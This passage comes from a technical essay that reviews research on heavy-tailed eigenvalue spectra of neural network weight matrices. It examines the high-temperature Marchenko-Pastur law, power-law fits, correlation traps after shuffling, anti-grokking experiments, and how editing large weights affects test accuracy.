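∏ᵢ exp(−V(λᵢ)) · ∏ᵢ<ⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/M).

The function V sets the general range of the eigenvalues. The second product is close to zero whenever two eigenvalues nearly coincide, so such pairs are unlikely, and κ controls how strongly the eigenvalues repel each other. The model gives the MP law when κ grows without limit as the matrix grows, but if κ stays finite, a tail replaces the bulk edge. Hodgkinson and colleagues call the resulting distribution the high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur (HTMP) law.

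They argue that κ is small when a matrix's rigid structure limits the directions its eigenvectors can take. For a symmetric 1000 × 1000 matrix with no special structure, κ is 1000. If the matrix is divided into blocks of size 10 and only the blocks along the diagonal are nonzero, κ is about 9. If it is fully diagonal, κ is 0. κ can be this small without any entry being unusually large. For weight matrices, the model predicts a spectrum that follows a power law until an exponential decline cuts it off.

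The HTMP law fits real spectra well. Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted it to a layer of the scaled-down AlexNet trained with different batch sizes, using an infinite κ for the most random-looking spectra and a κ of 0.001 for the heaviest tail. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) fits a related version to the last layers of a ResNet50 and of the language model Pythia-12B. But a good fit doesn't show that the proposed structure exists, since a flexible family of curves can match a spectrum with a different cause.

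The spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues is a more direct test, because under the model they should hardly repel each other. With κ = 5.5 and 500 eigenvalues, the exponent κ/M is only 0.011, compared with 1 for an unstructured matrix. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, measured these spacings in trained networks and fitted a parameter that is 0 for independent eigenvalues and 1 for full repulsion. The fitted values were 0.90, 0.94 and 1.05 for AlexNet's three fully connected layers, and between 0.92 and 0.97 for VGG19's.

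Neighbouring eigenvalues in these layers therefore repel each other almost as strongly as in an unstructured random matrix. This is evidence against the idea that weak repulsion literally causes the tail, although most of the measured spacings come from the bulk. Hodgkinson and colleagues use their formula to approximate the overall shape of the spectrum, and it may still work for that.

### Whether the tails follow a power law

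The shuffling test does not depend on the exact shape of the tail. But the shape affects whether the exponent α is meaningful, and researchers have reached different conclusions about what the shape is.

Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with several alternatives for the image-model layers they analysed. Either a pure power law or one with an exponential cut-off always fitted best.

Thamm and colleagues looked at how the exponent changes along the tail. They used the Hill estimator, which measures the local slope of the cumulative distribution on logarithmic axes. A true power law has the same slope throughout, so a plot of the estimates would have a long flat stretch. They found no such stretch in a small three-layer network, a scaled-down AlexNet or the second fully connected layer of AlexNet. In the last layer of VGG19, the estimate was about 1 over an intermediate range of eigenvalues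 and about 2 for the largest.

The spectral exponent α is one higher than the exponent of the cumulative distribution, so these values correspond to an α that rises from about 2 to about 3. Martin and Mahoney had fitted an α of 2.07 to the same layer of VGG19 and found that a power law with a cut-off described it best. The two groups therefore largely agree on the shape of this tail but disagree on whether a single exponent summarizes it well. Thamm and colleagues accept that the spectra are heavy-tailed but regard the fitted exponent as a heuristic for comparing them.

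*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) tested the power law against four alternatives on many more layers, taken from two image models and three language models. Adding up the paper's results over all 345 layers gives the following counts.

| Alternative to the power law | Power law fits better | Alternative fits better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
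| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
| Log-normal | 0 | 20 | 325 |
| Stretched exponential | 3 | 23 | 319 |
| Power law with a cut-off | 0 | 50 | 295 |

(The last row uses 14 layers for the image model ResNet34. The paper prints 17, but its percentages and the total number of layers imply 14.)

The zero in the last row was inevitable, because a pure power law is a special case of one with a cut-off and can never fit better. The first row shows that in 302 of the 345 layers, the test could not distinguish a power law from an exponential, which is not heavy-tailed. A single layer usually provides too little data to identify the shape. The significance levels are also approximate, because the test treats the eigenvalues as independent draws.

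The pure power law did worse with more data. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 copies of a small digit classifier and pooled the eigenvalues of each layer, which gave 51,200 values for most layers. The log-normal, the stretched exponential and the power law with a cut-off all fitted significantly better than the pure power law in every layer. A sample this large can reveal even small departures from an exact power law, so the power law may still be a reasonable rough description.

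### Whether the tail matters to the network

A tail that vanishes after a shuffle depends on the arrangement of the weights, but that arrangement may do nothing useful. For example, suppose a hidden unit uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 leaves the network's function unchanged. But the incoming weight matrix now has one enlarged row, as in matrix D, and this row can produce a spike that a global shuffle removes.

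Linear networks, which have no such units, allow even more freedom. Liu points out that if two successive layers have matrices A and B, one can replace A with SA and B with BS⁻¹ for any invertible matrix S. This keeps the product BA, and therefore the network's output, the same, but can change the spectra of the two layers arbitrarily.

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether the spectrum matters in trained networks. Their 100 networks for classifying digits had an average accuracy of 96.8%, and the average α of every layer was between 2 and 6, the range that supporters of the theory associate with good training. They then reset one layer at a time to its weights from before training. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, even though the reset often moved that layer's α far outside this range.

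When they replaced a layer with new random weights instead, accuracy fell to about 10%, chance level for ten digits. Yet α was similar after both replacements. The original random weights worked because the other layers had adapted to them during training. Their arrangement was therefore essential to the network, even though their spectrum looked like that of any other random matrix. Knowing whether a layer's spectrum is MP or heavy-tailed is thus not enough to tell whether its arrangement is useful.

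The researchers also trained networks while holding the singular values of every layer fixed, with α in one of three ranges (2 to 6, 10 to 12, or 18 to 20). All three groups reached similar accuracy. For the highest range it was about 90%, which is lower than with ordinary training. The researchers attribute the difference to fixing the singular values. A network can therefore learn this task without the supposedly favourable exponents, though recognizing digits is an easy task.

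A supporter of the theory could reply that a layer reset to its initial weights is untrained, so an α outside the favourable range describes it correctly. This is a reasonable defence of α as a measure of how much training has changed a layer, but it is less convincing if α is meant to measure how well the whole network performs, since the network still performed well after the reset.

Wilson and colleagues nevertheless found that the spectrum of the last layer can predict performance. They derived a measure of model quality that requires only the last layer's weights and correlated strongly with accuracy among image models and among the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. With its one free parameter at the optimal value, the measure depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. The score is best when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the measure does not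 simply favour heavier tails. They also derived an optimal heaviness under the HTMP law and used departures from it to detect underfitting and overfitting in image models.

These results are compatible with those of Mason-Williams and colleagues, who changed the spectrum directly and found that accuracy did not change with it. Wilson and colleagues compared networks trained in the usual way, where the same choices of data, size and training time can affect both the spectrum and the accuracy.

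## Interpreting outliers that survive the shuffle

Shuffling removes the tail from some layers and leaves outlier eigenvalues, called correlation traps, in others. Martin and his co-authors argue that looking for these traps in the weights can reveal overfitting without any training or test data. Their evidence comes mainly from small networks they trained with very large steps or for a very long time.

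### What a correlation trap is

In *SETOL*, a theoretical work on heavy-tailed self-regularization, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) define correlation traps in two ways that do not always agree. The usual definition is an outlier eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix. They also describe a trap as a weight matrix with an anomalously large mean, and write that an eigenvalue beyond the edge implies such a mean.

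A large enough mean produces an outlier, as in matrix C, but an outlier that survives the shuffle doesn't imply a large mean. In matrix B, the entry of 60 raises the mean of the 250,000 entries by only 0.00024, while a mean needs to be about 0.045 to produce an outlier in a matrix of that shape. Martin and Hinrichs themselves mention a few very large entries as another possible cause. Outliers from either cause survive the shuffle, and later papers define a trap as any outlier that does.

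The name comes from Martin and Hinrichs's conjecture that whatever causes the outlier may also "trap" the real correlations in the layer's original matrix and keep them from forming a clean power-law tail. They wanted to find such layers because spurious large eigenvalues can distort the fitted exponent α.

The name "trap" can mislead, because a shuffled matrix has no learned correlations left to trap. Suppose shuffling a trained layer gives nine traps on average. Scrambling the layer's weights removes the learned correlations but keeps the same entries, so further shuffles still give nine traps on average. The average trap count depends only on the entry distribution and the shape of the matrix. Prakash and Martin likewise write that the shuffled trap "is not the learned pattern itself".

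Martin and Hinrichs say they do not fully understand where traps come from, and they do not claim that every trap harms the network. Some may come from a harmless drift in the mean, which training does not control.

### Traps from unstable training

To produce a trap deliberately, Martin and Hinrichs trained a three-layer network, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.01 to 0.32 by repeated doubling. In a separate experiment, they lowered the batch size from 32 to 1. They trained five networks from different random starts at each setting and stopped each one when its training loss no longer improved.

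Test error fell as the learning rate increased to 16 times its starting value, then rose sharply at 32 times. Reducing the batch size had almost the same effect: error was lowest at a batch size of 2 and rose sharply at 1. At both extremes, α in the first layer fell below 2 and the results varied more between random starts.

Martin and Hinrichs show the shuffled spectrum of the first layer at the two highest learning rates. At 16 times the starting learning rate, the largest shuffled eigenvalue lies at the bulk edge. At 32 times, one eigenvalue lies clearly outside the bulk, so the trap appeared at the same learning rate that reduced accuracy. They write that very small batches also cause traps, but they show no shuffled spectrum for the batch-size experiment.

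Training error rose along with test error in these networks, so they were not overfitted in the usual sense of performing well on training data and poorly on new data. In this experiment, the trap accompanied a failure of training. Steps that are too large can prevent a network from settling on a solution, and they could also push a few weights far from the rest. A single pair of spectra is too little evidence to establish how reliably the trap appears.

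### Training long after the network generalizes

Prakash and Martin's experiments come closer to ordinary overfitting. In grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022, a network first fits its training data almost perfectly but performs badly on new data, and much later its accuracy on new data suddenly rises. Prakash and Martin kept training after that rise and found that accuracy on new data eventually fell again, a late decline they call anti-grokking.

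Prakash and Martin's main network is the digit classifier from earlier sections, with two hidden layers of 200 units and an output layer of 10. They trained it on only 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and tested it on the standard 10,000. They multiplied the usual initial weights by 8 to encourage grokking, and used AdamW, a version of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0005. Training ran for 10 million steps of 200 images each, so the network saw each image two million times.

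Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps and stayed above 99%. Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps, then fell to about 50% by the end. That is still well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, although Prakash and Martin describe the fall in their February 2026 paper as a collapse "back to chance".

The outlier counts below come from the hidden layers at the end of each stage. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was either off or set to 0.01.

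| Layer and setting | Before generalizing (about 10⁵ steps) | Best test accuracy (10⁶ steps) | After the decline (10⁷ steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, no weight decay | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| Second layer, no weight decay | 0 | 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| First layer, weight decay | 0 | 0 | 2.0 ± 0.0 |
| Second layer, weight decay | 0 | 0 | 1.0 ± 0.0 |

With weight decay, test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then stayed close to it for a long time. Fewer traps therefore went with a smaller loss of accuracy, but the comparison is less clear than the averages of 7.5 and 2.0 traps suggest, because a count of 2 is within one standard deviation (5.6) of the higher average. In the second layer, the count was 1 whether accuracy collapsed or barely changed.

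The table's counts also conflict with other counts in the same paper. At the final checkpoint without weight decay, Prakash and Martin found 36 traps across the three layers, and repeated shuffles late in training averaged between 34 and 38. The output layer has only 10 eigenvalues, so at least 24 of the traps must be in the hidden layers, nearly three times the 8.5 in the table. They don't explain the difference. In all the counts, traps are much more common after the decline, but their absolute number is uncertain.

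Prakash and Martin repeated the experiment with initial weights of a different scale to test whether traps merely reflect the overall size of the weights. The February paper gives the multiplier for the published results as 4 instead of 8. Traps were again absent until late in training, when the three layers averaged 7.00, 1.17 and 5.50 traps. Test accuracy averaged 89% in the middle stage and 62% in the last.

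The overall size of the weights could not have explained the traps, because multiplying a matrix by a constant multiplies every eigenvalue and the bulk edge by the same factor, leaving the number of outliers unchanged. Traps require some weights to grow much more than the rest. The experiment is still useful for checking that the late decline does not depend on one particular starting scale.

Prakash and Martin also conclude from this run that the norm of the weights (the square root of their summed squares) does not distinguish the stages by itself. The norm averaged 17.5, 16.8 and 27.6 in the three stages, so it rose late in training, though it varied widely. Extreme weights can raise the norm as well as produce traps. Two weights as large in magnitude as the −14.8 in the original run would raise it from 16.8 to about 27.

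**Modular addition.** The second setting is a small one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Training accuracy was 100% in all three stages, while test accuracy averaged 40%, then 97%, then 68%. None of the eight weight matrices had traps in the first two stages. In the last stage, each had between 3 and 7, for a total of 39.

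This experiment suggests that the trap count is a better sign of the late decline than the exponent α. Traps appeared in both networks, but α moved in opposite directions. In the digit classifier, α fell from 3.6 to 0.9 in the first layer and from 2.3 to 1.3 in the second. In the modular-addition transformer, the average α rose from 2.02 to 3.89.

The modular-addition network also shows that a network can lose accuracy while keeping traces of the rule it learned. Prakash and Martin decomposed its representations of the 113 numbers into waves of different frequencies. At peak accuracy, six frequencies accounted for 89% of the strength of the input representations. After the decline, the same six were still the strongest, but their combined share was only 12%, with the rest spread over many other frequencies.

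The largest network is a GPT-2-style model with eight transformer layers. Prakash and Martin trained it from scratch on an artificial set of facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The model had to combine pairs of facts. For example, it would have to work out where Ann's mother works from "Ann's mother is Beth" and "Beth works at the bank". They tested it on unseen combinations of facts that had appeared separately in training.

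The model learned the task but later lost a substantial part of its test accuracy, while its training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Traps began to appear around when the test loss started to rise from its minimum. At the first checkpoint in the late stage, one representative layer had 51 traps.

### How the results changed between papers

Prakash and Martin reported these experiments in three papers, and some of the numbers and explanations changed. The last column of the table refers to the latest version of the May 2026 paper.

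| | June 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Digit classifier | Digit classifier, modular addition | Digit classifier, modular addition, GPT-2-style model |
| Main sign of the late decline | Exponent α | Trap count | Trap count |
| Traps at best test accuracy, no weight decay | 1 in each hidden layer | 0 | 0 in one table, 2.33 in another |
| Eigenvalue of a prominent trap | 10^6.5 | 10^6.5 | 6.3 |
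| Role of the mean | Traps shift the mean | Traps shift the mean | Centring leaves nearly all traps |

The change in the trap's eigenvalue corrects an impossible value of 10^6.5, or about 3.2 million. The trap is in the second layer of the digit classifier, whose weight matrix is 200 by 200. The February paper gives −4.68 as an example of the extreme weights in that layer after the decline. Even if all 40,000 weights were −4.68, the top eigenvalue would be only about 4,400.

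An eigenvalue of 6.3 is much easier to explain. The fitted σ for this spectrum was 0.988, which puts the bulk edge at about 3.9. Under the single-entry formula, one weight about 29 standard deviations from zero would produce an outlier at 6.3. That weight would account for about 2% of the layer's variance and leave a bulk with σ of about 0.99, close to the fitted value. The weight of −4.68 would be extreme enough if the rest of the layer had a standard deviation of about 0.16, but that is half of what the initialization Prakash and Martin describe would give. The explanation is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

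The counts at peak accuracy matter more for the interpretation. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, the June 2025 paper, lists one trap in each hidden layer at that point, although its text says there were none before the decline. Later papers changed both counts to zero. But when Prakash and Martin compared shuffling with drawing weights at random, they found an average of 2.33 traps across the three layers at five checkpoints from the successful stage. Their summary of repeated runs describes this stage as having "few or no traps", which fits all the results better than zero.

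If a few traps appear while the network still generalizes well, they might give early warning of the decline. They would also show that a network can have traps and still perform well. It isn't possible to tell from the published averages which reading is better, because they don't show whether the traps appeared only at the last of the five checkpoints, just before accuracy began to fall.

Later tests contradicted the explanation based on the mean. The first two papers say that traps cause a large shift in the mean weight, but nearly all the traps remained in the May paper's centring test.

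### Whether traps indicate overfitting

The May paper's abstract in the 2026 ICML programme says the method "detects the onset of overfitting", though Prakash and Martin add that individual traps may be harmless. The experiments support the narrower claim that, in three kinds of network, traps became common when a model that had generalized began to lose that ability.

No matrix had any traps during the earlier overfitting, before the modular-addition network generalized. At that stage, the network had memorized its training examples perfectly but answered an average of only 40% of new ones correctly, which is overfitting by the usual definition. Prakash and Martin treat the absence of traps as an advantage, because the trap count then separates two stages that look alike by accuracy. But a count of zero does not rule out overfitting in an unfamiliar model for someone who has only the model's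 weights.

A positive trap count is not conclusive either. The digit classifier with weight decay had three traps in its hidden layers and stayed close to its best accuracy. Martin and Hinrichs's network had a trap when it failed to fit even its training data.

Traps and falling accuracy can appear together without one causing the other. Both could result from two million passes through the same images. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights can keep moving quickly even when the gradients are tiny. Without weight decay to shrink them, some weights could drift to extreme values while accuracy on new images falls for other reasons. Weight decay would then reduce both the traps and the loss of accuracy, as it did in the experiment.

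Comparisons with other measures do not settle this question. Prakash and Martin found that activation sparsity (the share of units that are nearly inactive) rose through both the successful stage and the decline. Their measure of the network's sensitivity to deleting a tenth of its weights stayed mostly flat. But *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* reports that absolute weight entropy, −Σ|w| log |w|, fell sharply during the decline. Like the trap count, this entropy depends only on the sizes of the weights.

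In their February paper, Prakash and Martin go further and link traps to memorized digits. In the collapsed classifier, the top singular vector of the first layer looks like an 8 when displayed as an image, and the incoming weights of some units look like digits. These patterns depend on the arrangement of many weights in the original matrix. A shuffle destroys them, so they cannot produce an outlier in the shuffled spectrum. Large weights and digit-like patterns may develop together, but a trap by itself is not evidence of a memorized image.

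Prakash and Martin are more careful about this in the May paper. They report that the collapsed network classifies almost any random-noise image as a 5, with nearly the same confidence each time, and gives similar answers when the pixels of real digits are scrambled. They conclude that the network is brittle, but say that the test does not identify a unique cause.

They do not claim that every kind of overfitting produces traps, and they advise against using trap counts as a universal score of model quality or safety. In all three experiments, generalization is delayed and later declines, and the published curves for modular addition and the GPT-2-style model average only two runs each. Stronger evidence would come from networks that overfit quickly, for example because many of their training labels are wrong, and from networks that train for equally long without losing accuracy.

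The matrices are also small, so a smaller weight can produce an outlier on its own. A weight of about 11 standard deviations is enough in the transformer's 114 by 128 input matrix, compared with 64 in AlexNet's second layer. The same extreme weight could therefore produce a trap in one of these experiments but have no visible effect on the spectrum of a large model.

### When a spike helps and when it harms

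Prakash and Martin give a theoretical reason why a trap might matter, using the idea of self-averaging from statistical physics. A quantity is self-averaging if its relative fluctuations vanish as the system grows, as happens when many small contributions average out. If one direction carries much of the variance, a quantity that depends on that direction may keep fluctuating from sample to sample even as the system grows. A large eigenvalue does not have this effect on a quantity that doesn't depend on the corresponding direction, so Prakash and Martin say that a trap does not automatically make a network's error on new data unpredictable.

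They make this more concrete with a regression problem, using a special case of a result by Jiping Li and Rishi Sonthalia. The problem has n training examples with d features each, and c = d/n is greater than 1, so there are more features than examples. The features are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is 1 + γ. The target is a linear function of the features plus noise, and the model uses the coefficients with the smallest norm that fit the training data exactly.

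Let ρ be the component of the true coefficients along the spike, b the length of the remaining part, and v the variance of the noise. In large problems, the error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, approaches

v/(c − 1) + (1 − 1/c) · [b² + ρ² · c²(1 + γ)/(c + γ)²].

Only the last term depends on γ, and the spike affects it in two opposite ways. New examples vary more along the spike, so any mistake in that coefficient causes a larger prediction error, which gives the factor 1 + γ. But the training examples also vary more along the spike, which makes the coefficient easier to learn and gives the (c + γ)² in the denominator.

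With ten times as many features as examples (c = 10), the spike multiplies the ρ² term as follows:

| Spike strength γ | Multiplier | Can the spike be detected? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No spike |
| 2 | 2.1 | No |
| 8 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 80 | 1 | Yes |
| 400 | 0.24 | Yes |

The spike is harmful when γ is below c(c − 2), which is 80 here, and helpful above that. It separates from the bulk of the feature spectrum when γ exceeds √c, or about 3.2. A spike of strength 2 doubles this part of the error without being visible in the spectrum, while one of strength 400 is easy to see and reduces this part of the error by three quarters. When c is below about 2.6, every detectable spike helps. If ρ is zero, the target does not depend on the spike's direction, and the spike has no effect at any strength.

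Whether a spike counts as harmful also depends on how one measures error. A stronger spike increases the target's variance. At γ = 8, the error along the spike is 2.8 times as large, but the target's variance in that direction is 9 times as large, so the model explains a greater share of it. Prakash and Martin note that their result concerns absolute error. The part of the error that does not come from noise, as a fraction of the noiseless target's total variance, is always smaller with a spike than without one.

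In the regression model, an outlier can help or harm, but the model cannot be used to predict which will happen in a trained network. Its spike is in the covariance of the features, whereas a trap is in a shuffled weight matrix. The two are plausibly connected, because a very large weight makes one unit vary strongly, which gives the next layer features with a spike. However, the effect on error depends on ρ, the alignment between that spike and the task. Shuffling destroys this alignment, so ρ cannot be recovered from the shuffled spectrum. Prakash and Martin test whether a particular trap is harmful by editing the original weights and measuring how the network's test error changes.

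## Removing large entries or surviving modes and repeating the test

If a few very large weights cause the traps in a collapsed network, removing those weights and shuffling again should remove the traps. Prakash and Martin tried this on their digit classifier after its accuracy on new images had collapsed. They also removed the traps directly and continued training to see whether the network would recover.

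### Editing the largest weights

Prakash and Martin edited the K largest weights in two ways, where K is the number of traps. The first edit set these weights to zero. The second, a matched edit, changed them by the same total amount that removing the traps would change the layer, which was too little to bring them to zero. The table gives the average number of outliers across the three layers, with the standard deviation between shuffles.

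| Edit before shuffling | Outliers |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 ± 2.4 |
| Subtract each layer's mean | 36.4 ± 1.8 |
| Change the K largest weights by the matched amount | 37.6 ± 2.4 |
| Set the K largest weights to zero | 22.8 ± 3.6 |

Setting the weights to zero removed 40% of the outliers, while centring removed less than 5% and the matched edit made even less difference.

Prakash and Martin conclude from these results that traps are "more complex than just the largest weights". They add that a trap mapped back to the original layer involves smaller weights as well as very large ones. The K largest weights do not account for every trap, but the remaining traps must still come from the sizes of the weights, because a global shuffle preserves nothing else.

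### What could cause the remaining outliers

Prakash and Martin wrote in their February paper that an outlier that survives the shuffle must be a "pure-magnitude" signal. The 22.8 outliers left after the zeroing must therefore come from the sizes of the other weights, which could produce them in several ways.

The largest weights can hide outliers caused by slightly smaller ones, because they raise the cutoff. Suppose the 1000 by 250 noise matrix contains 20 entries of 60 noise standard deviations and 10 of 30. The large entries raise the total variance to about 1.32, so a bulk edge calculated from that variance would be 2.98. The smaller entries produce eigenvalues near 2.43, which is below this edge, so an analyst would count only 20 outliers. Setting the 20 largest entries to zero lowers the calculated edge to about 2.33, and 10 new outliers appear. Removing one entry per counted outlier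 therefore reduces the count only from 20 to 10, even though large entries caused all the outliers.

WeightWatcher estimates the variance from the bulk instead of using the total. This should reduce the effect but may not eliminate it, because the bulk of the collapsed first layer no longer had the MP shape.

In factor analysis, a strong factor can likewise hide weaker ones. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes Dobriban and Owen's remedy, deflation, which removes the strong components before testing for weaker ones. The equivalent for traps is to zero the largest weights, count the traps again, zero one more weight for each new trap, and repeat until no traps remain.

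Several weights that are each too small to produce an outlier can produce one together if a shuffle puts them in the same row or column. *Outliers in spectrum of sparse Wigner matrices* (Tikhomirov and Youssef, 2019) proves a version of this for large symmetric matrices whose entries are mostly zero and otherwise bounded. In these matrices, outliers appear when the largest squared row norm exceeds twice its typical value. If the entries are independent, this happens when the average number of nonzero entries per row is below about 2.6 times the natural logarithm of the number of rows.

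For 1000 rows, that is about 18 nonzero entries per row. If each nonzero entry is 1 or −1, its size is only about 7.5 standard deviations, compared with a single-entry threshold of 32. A shuffled matrix can therefore have outliers even when its largest entry is far below the threshold, because some rows receive about twice as many nonzero entries as usual. The figure of 18 is approximate because the theorem is about the limit of large matrices.

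Prakash and Martin favoured this kind of explanation in an earlier version of the May paper, where they wrote that a trap often comes from several large or moderately large weights together rather than from one extraordinary weight.

### Clipping at a series of thresholds

Zeroing a fixed number of weights tests only one point on a curve. A sharper test would clip every weight above a chosen size and then lower that size step by step:

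1. Choose a size t, and replace every weight larger than t in magnitude by t or −t, keeping its sign.
2. Centre and standardize the layer again.
3. Shuffle it many times, refit the bulk and count the outliers.
4. Repeat with a smaller t.

The number of outliers must eventually reach zero as large entries are removed, because weights of ordinary size cannot produce outliers in a centred, shuffled matrix. The useful measurement is the entry size at which the number falls, compared with the single-entry threshold, which is 20 standard deviations for the first layer of the digit classifier.

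If isolated weights cause the traps, clipping at 30 standard deviations should leave the count unchanged. Each large weight would still produce an outlier, but it would be near 2.6, closer to the bulk edge of 2.27. The count should then drop sharply as the clipping threshold t approaches 20. If groups of moderate weights cause the traps, the count should fall more gradually and reach zero only when t is well below 20.

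The standard deviation in this comparison should be calculated from the ordinary weights alone. Including the weights under test would increase it and make those weights look less extreme.

One can also remove the rows and columns with the largest norms from the shuffled matrix, which would also remove outliers caused by groups of moderate weights. Rebrova (2018), in *Constructive regularization of the random matrix norm*, proves that zeroing a small fraction of these rows and columns brings the top singular value of a large square matrix almost back to its normal order of magnitude, provided the entries are independent and symmetric about zero, with finite variance. Rebrova and Vershynin's *Norms of random matrices* (2016) proves that zeroing a small submatrix can restore the normal order exactly when the entries have mean zero and finite variance. If the variance is infinite, the excess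 is spread too widely for this to work. Both results concern only the order of magnitude, so they do not guarantee that every outlier disappears.

### Editing a trap in shuffled coordinates

A trap belongs to the shuffled matrix, so removing it from the network requires undoing the shuffle. Prakash and Martin save the permutation used for the shuffle and find the outlier's singular vectors. They then suppress that part of the shuffled matrix, or replace its vector with a random one, and reverse the permutation. This returns every weight to its original position, with its value changed by a small or large amount.

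The trap contributes τuvᵀ to the shuffled matrix, where τ is its singular value and u and v are its singular vectors. If the large entry has size s in a matrix with unit noise, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas for the singular vectors imply that this term contributes s − NM/s³ to the entry. Removing the term completely therefore leaves NM/s³, or about 1.2 for matrix B, the noise matrix with a single entry of 60. Whenever s is above the threshold, the remainder is below it, so the entry can't produce a trap in later shuffles either.

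A smaller edit may not have the same effect. The next table compares five edits of matrix B. The size of an edit is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights.

| Edit to matrix B | Size of edit | Large entry afterwards | Top eigenvalue after a fresh shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Lower the trap's singular value to the bulk edge | 23 | 41 | 3.1 |
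| Use an edit of the same size on the large entry alone | 23 | 37 | 2.8 |
| Remove the trap's term completely | 70 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Set the large entry to zero | 60 | 0 | 2.3 |

The third row shows why the matched edit in Prakash and Martin's experiment is weak evidence. A change of 23 shrinks the large entry considerably but leaves it above the threshold of 22.4, so the number of traps stays the same even though the entry is the trap's only cause. A count of 37.6 after a limited edit is therefore compatible with large weights causing every trap, which makes the zeroing experiment more informative.

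The presence of smaller weights in a trap is also not evidence that they help cause it. In matrix B, about 70% of the squared change from removing the trap falls on the large entry, and the rest falls on ordinary weights, mostly ones that the shuffle happened to place in the same row or column. A different shuffle would put different weights there. Undoing the shuffle scatters these changes across the original layer, with no relation to what the network learned.

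### Continuing training after the edit

Prakash and Martin trained the collapsed classifier for another 3,000 epochs (passes through the training images) to test whether traps affect performance. They compared removing the traps with making the matched edit and with making no edit.

| Treatment | Test accuracy | Average outliers |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 50.75% | 37.8 |
| Matched edit of the largest weights | 58.92% | 10.6 |
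| Trap removal | 64.46% | 2.2 |

Trap removal gave the best result, 5.54 percentage points above the matched edit, and restored training accuracy to 100%. The network still recovered only part of what it had lost. In the repeated experiment with a different starting scale, networks averaged 89% while they generalized.

Large weights also play a bigger role in these results than in the one-shot counts. The matched edit raised accuracy about 60% as much as trap removal did, and training with it ended with 72% fewer outliers than training without an edit. A single matched edit had left 37.6 outliers, so nearly all of this decline happened during further training.

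The reason trap removal did better is less clear. The two edits had the same total size, but trap removal both shrinks large weights and slightly changes many others. These small changes might have helped the network leave a bad solution, whether or not they were related to the traps. Random changes of the same total size would test this. Clipping the weights just below the threshold and then continuing training would show whether shrinking the large weights is enough.

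The low trap count after 3,000 epochs also doesn't rule out the traps returning later. With 1,000 images in batches of 200, as in the original training, 3,000 epochs take only 15,000 steps, while the traps developed over millions of steps. In the earlier version of the paper, Prakash and Martin reported that a trap typically reappears when training continues after its removal.

### Ranking traps by their effect on the output

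Prakash and Martin also test which traps matter to a network without using its training or test data. They run random inputs through the original network and through a copy with one trap suppressed, then compare the outputs. The inputs are random tokens for the two transformers and Gaussian noise for the digit classifier.

For each input, the two networks give probability distributions p and q over the possible answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart they are. With m as the average of p and q,

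JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m),

where the sums run over the answers. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2 if they do not overlap at all. Averaging it over the random inputs gives a score for each trap. A score near zero means that the trap has little influence on the network's answers to those inputs.

In the three experiments, this score correlated with the effect of the trap on test performance at 0.850, 0.898 and 0.711. For the digit classifier, scores from random inputs correlated with scores from real digits at 0.825. The ranking is therefore useful even without real data, although a correlation of 0.711 accounts for only about half of the variation in the effect. Scores can be compared only within one network, because their scale depends on the model and the strength of its traps.

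The score does not show whether a trap is harmful, because suppressing either a useful or a harmful part of the network changes its answers. Distinguishing the two requires labelled test data. Random inputs may also miss traps that matter only for real inputs.

The direct tests gave mixed results. In the collapsed classifier, replacing one trap direction in the first layer with a random vector greatly reduced the network's tendency to predict 5. But the earlier version of the paper reports that removing most traps either lowered test accuracy further or had little effect. Its definition of a harmful trap included any trap whose replacement raised or lowered test accuracy. The latest version places more emphasis on continued training, which lets the network adjust to the edit.

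These experiments show that the weights involved in traps influence the network's answers and that editing those weights can help the network recover, but they don't establish that the outlier in the shuffled spectrum causes the loss of accuracy. The same large weights could separately produce the outlier after a shuffle and reduce accuracy in their original positions.

### When a learned pattern consists of a few large weights

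The shuffling test separates large entries from learned arrangements, but a few large weights can themselves be learned patterns. Suppose one pixel near the edge is nonzero in only one of the 1,000 training images. A large weight from that pixel affects the network's answer to that training image and no other. The network could memorize that image through this weight.

A shuffle destroys a pattern only if the pattern is spread over enough weights. Dobriban states this condition for column-wise shuffles using a factor's loadings, which measure how strongly the factor affects each variable. The ratio of the loadings' 4-norm to their 2-norm must tend to zero. If a factor affects k variables equally, this ratio is k^(−1/4), which is 1 for a single variable and about 0.3 for 100.

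For a global shuffle, the single-entry threshold gives a similar rule. A pattern of strength s spread evenly over k cells changes each one by s/√k. In units of the noise, each cell can produce its own outlier after a shuffle if

k < s²/√(NM).

In the 1000 by 250 matrix, a pattern of strength 60 meets this condition only if it occupies seven cells or fewer, while a pattern of strength 200 can occupy up to about 80 cells and still meet it.

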